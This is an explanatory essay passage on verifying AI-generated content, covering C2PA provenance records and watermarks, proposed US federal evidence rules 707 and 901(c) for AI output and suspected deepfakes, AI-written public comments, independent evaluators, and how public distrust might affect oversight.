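Provenance records state where a file came from and, in some cases, who has edited it, so people can avoid guessing from its appearance. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid videos*, OpenAI says that videos downloaded from Sora, its video generator, carry visible watermarks and C2PA records. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin.

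A valid record can settle where a file came from, as Google's watermark did for the image of Nicolás Maduro. But a screenshot can strip out the record, and platforms often fail to act on it.

A missing record is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how many genuine pictures have one. Suppose 2% of 10,000 news pictures are fake, no fake has a valid camera record, and 30% of the genuine pictures do. Of the 7,060 pictures without a record, 200 are fake, or about 3%, so a missing record is little cause for worry. If 90% of genuine pictures had a record, about 17% of those without one would be fake, and viewers would have good reason to be warier of them.

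Developers can mark text as well. A language model usually has several plausible options for the next word, and the developer can make some of them slightly more likely. Readers won't notice, but software that checks for the pattern can detect it in a long passage. In an August 2026 article on Techdirt, Mike Masnick criticised the EU's AI Act for requiring AI companies to mark their output, and Anthropic for marking text more broadly than the law seemed to require. He argued that marking would mostly burden people who use the tools properly.

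Masnick has a point. Like an AI label on accurate news, a watermark could make readers doubt an honest report that its author polished with a chatbot.

### Proposed court rules

Courts need rules both for evidence that a party admits is AI-made and for evidence that might be a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for US federal courts, has worked on both for about three years.

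Its draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party presents without an expert witness, such as a facial recognition match reported by someone who only operated the software. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. The committee's notes advise judges to ask whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case. Asking this would help identify deepfake detectors that do well only on clean test data.

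Its draft Rule 901(c) covers suspected deepfakes. At present, a party presenting a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is genuine. The draft would work in two steps:

1. The party challenging the recording must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the challenger does so, the party relying on the recording must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

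This seems a good way to limit the liar's dividend without ignoring real fakes. It also shows why base rates matter. If 2% of recordings were fake, one flagged by the detector above would have a 27% chance of being fabricated, so a flag alone should not be enough to pass the first step. But lawyers probably challenge suspicious recordings more often than ordinary ones. If 11% of challenged recordings were fake, a flagged one would have a 69% chance of being fabricated.

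Judges already have some power over baseless claims. In one case the committee cites, an appeals court approved excluding a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case. In another, a judge overturned a verdict after a defence lawyer claimed without basis that the other side's videos were "manufactured".

Neither draft is in force, so there is no evidence yet that either works. The committee saw no present need for a deepfake rule, partly because courts have rarely faced the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026), but the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed.

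*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which an informant gave the US government a fabricated recording that led to a federal indictment in Texas. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication became public in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recording.

Progress on the rules has been slow. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent Rule 707 back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

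### AI-written public comments

US government agencies usually have to invite public comments on proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. AI makes it easy to send thousands of comments that seem to come from different people. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 comments written by an early language model to a federal consultation on Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments, and people he later tested could not tell them from human ones. He told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

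New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 consultation on internet regulation were fake, and their senders mostly used methods simpler than AI. Synthetic content therefore explains only part of any loss of trust in consultations.

An agency could try to filter out AI-written comments, but a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would reject 5,000 of every 100,000 human-written comments. It might also reject comments from people who used a chatbot to express their own views in a second language. Someone who learned that the agency had discarded her comment for this reason would be right to trust the agency less.

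A better approach is to judge comments by their content. Agencies are not supposed to count comments as votes, so a thousand versions of one argument should carry no more weight than a single good version. AI can group similar comments so that officials read each argument once, though staff would need to check samples from each group in case the software had merged different points. This would limit the effect of mass fake comments on the final rule. It is unknown whether it would also preserve public trust in consultations.

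### Outside evaluators

Most people cannot test a chatbot or detector thoroughly, and companies often keep the details secret. Independent evaluators with access to the system can test it for the public. The notes to draft Rule 707 recommend that judges consider whether an organisation independent of the developer has evaluated an AI system, and whether evaluators and the opposing party could get access to it.

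People then have to trust the evaluator, which helps only if they have better reasons to trust it than to trust the company. Good reasons include a record of publishing unwelcome findings, enough access to find faults, and income that does not depend on a favourable result. Westwood's objection to Prolific's study of fake survey respondents was about this kind of access.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, publishes findings that are unwelcome to the company. In September 2026, it harshly criticised Meta's deepfake rules and asked the company to prioritise AI content that users report, according to Karissa Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026). Less than three months later, Meta introduced new limits on undisclosed AI content. The timing does not prove that the criticism caused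 the change, and we cannot tell from either event whether users came to trust Meta's labels by the right amount.

An experiment could test that by giving all participants the same detector and randomly assigning half of them to read an independent report on its error rates. If the report worked, its readers would accept more of the detector's correct verdicts and reject more of its wrong ones than the other participants. If they accepted more of both, the report would have raised trust without improving judgement.

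### From public distrust to weaker oversight

Distrust could weaken oversight if people ignore accurate checks, or if they turn to unreliable AI because they trust nobody else. Researchers have measured only parts of this chain:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| AI verdicts change people's judgements | Measured in experiments |
| People in countries with low trust in news use chatbots more to check sources | Measured in a survey, but only as an association |
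| False alarms lead people to ignore a good detector | Inferred, mainly from experiments on forecasts |
| Fear of fakes makes institutions less open to scrutiny | Inferred from officials' arguments |
| Public distrust makes oversight of AI systems weaker | Inferred, and the opposite is possible |

The association in the second row comes from the Reuters Institute's survey. Across 45 countries and territories, 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them about the reliability of news sources. This use ranks especially high in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. People there may reasonably prefer a chatbot to a government-controlled newspaper. But the survey cannot show that distrust caused this use, or that people got better answers from chatbots.

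Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* gives a recent American example of the fourth row. It reports that the federal judiciary's policymaking body raised the risk of deepfakes when it opposed two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms. If such arguments succeed, fear of fakes will leave the public with fewer genuine recordings of courts. But the judiciary already opposed cameras for other reasons, so deepfakes may not have changed its position.

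The last row is the least certain. People who distrust AI may refuse to use it even where it would help them catch mistakes, such as in a large set of documents that nobody has time to read. They may also demand stricter testing and more human review, which would strengthen oversight. A poll that finds half of Americans wary of AI's answers cannot show which response is more common.
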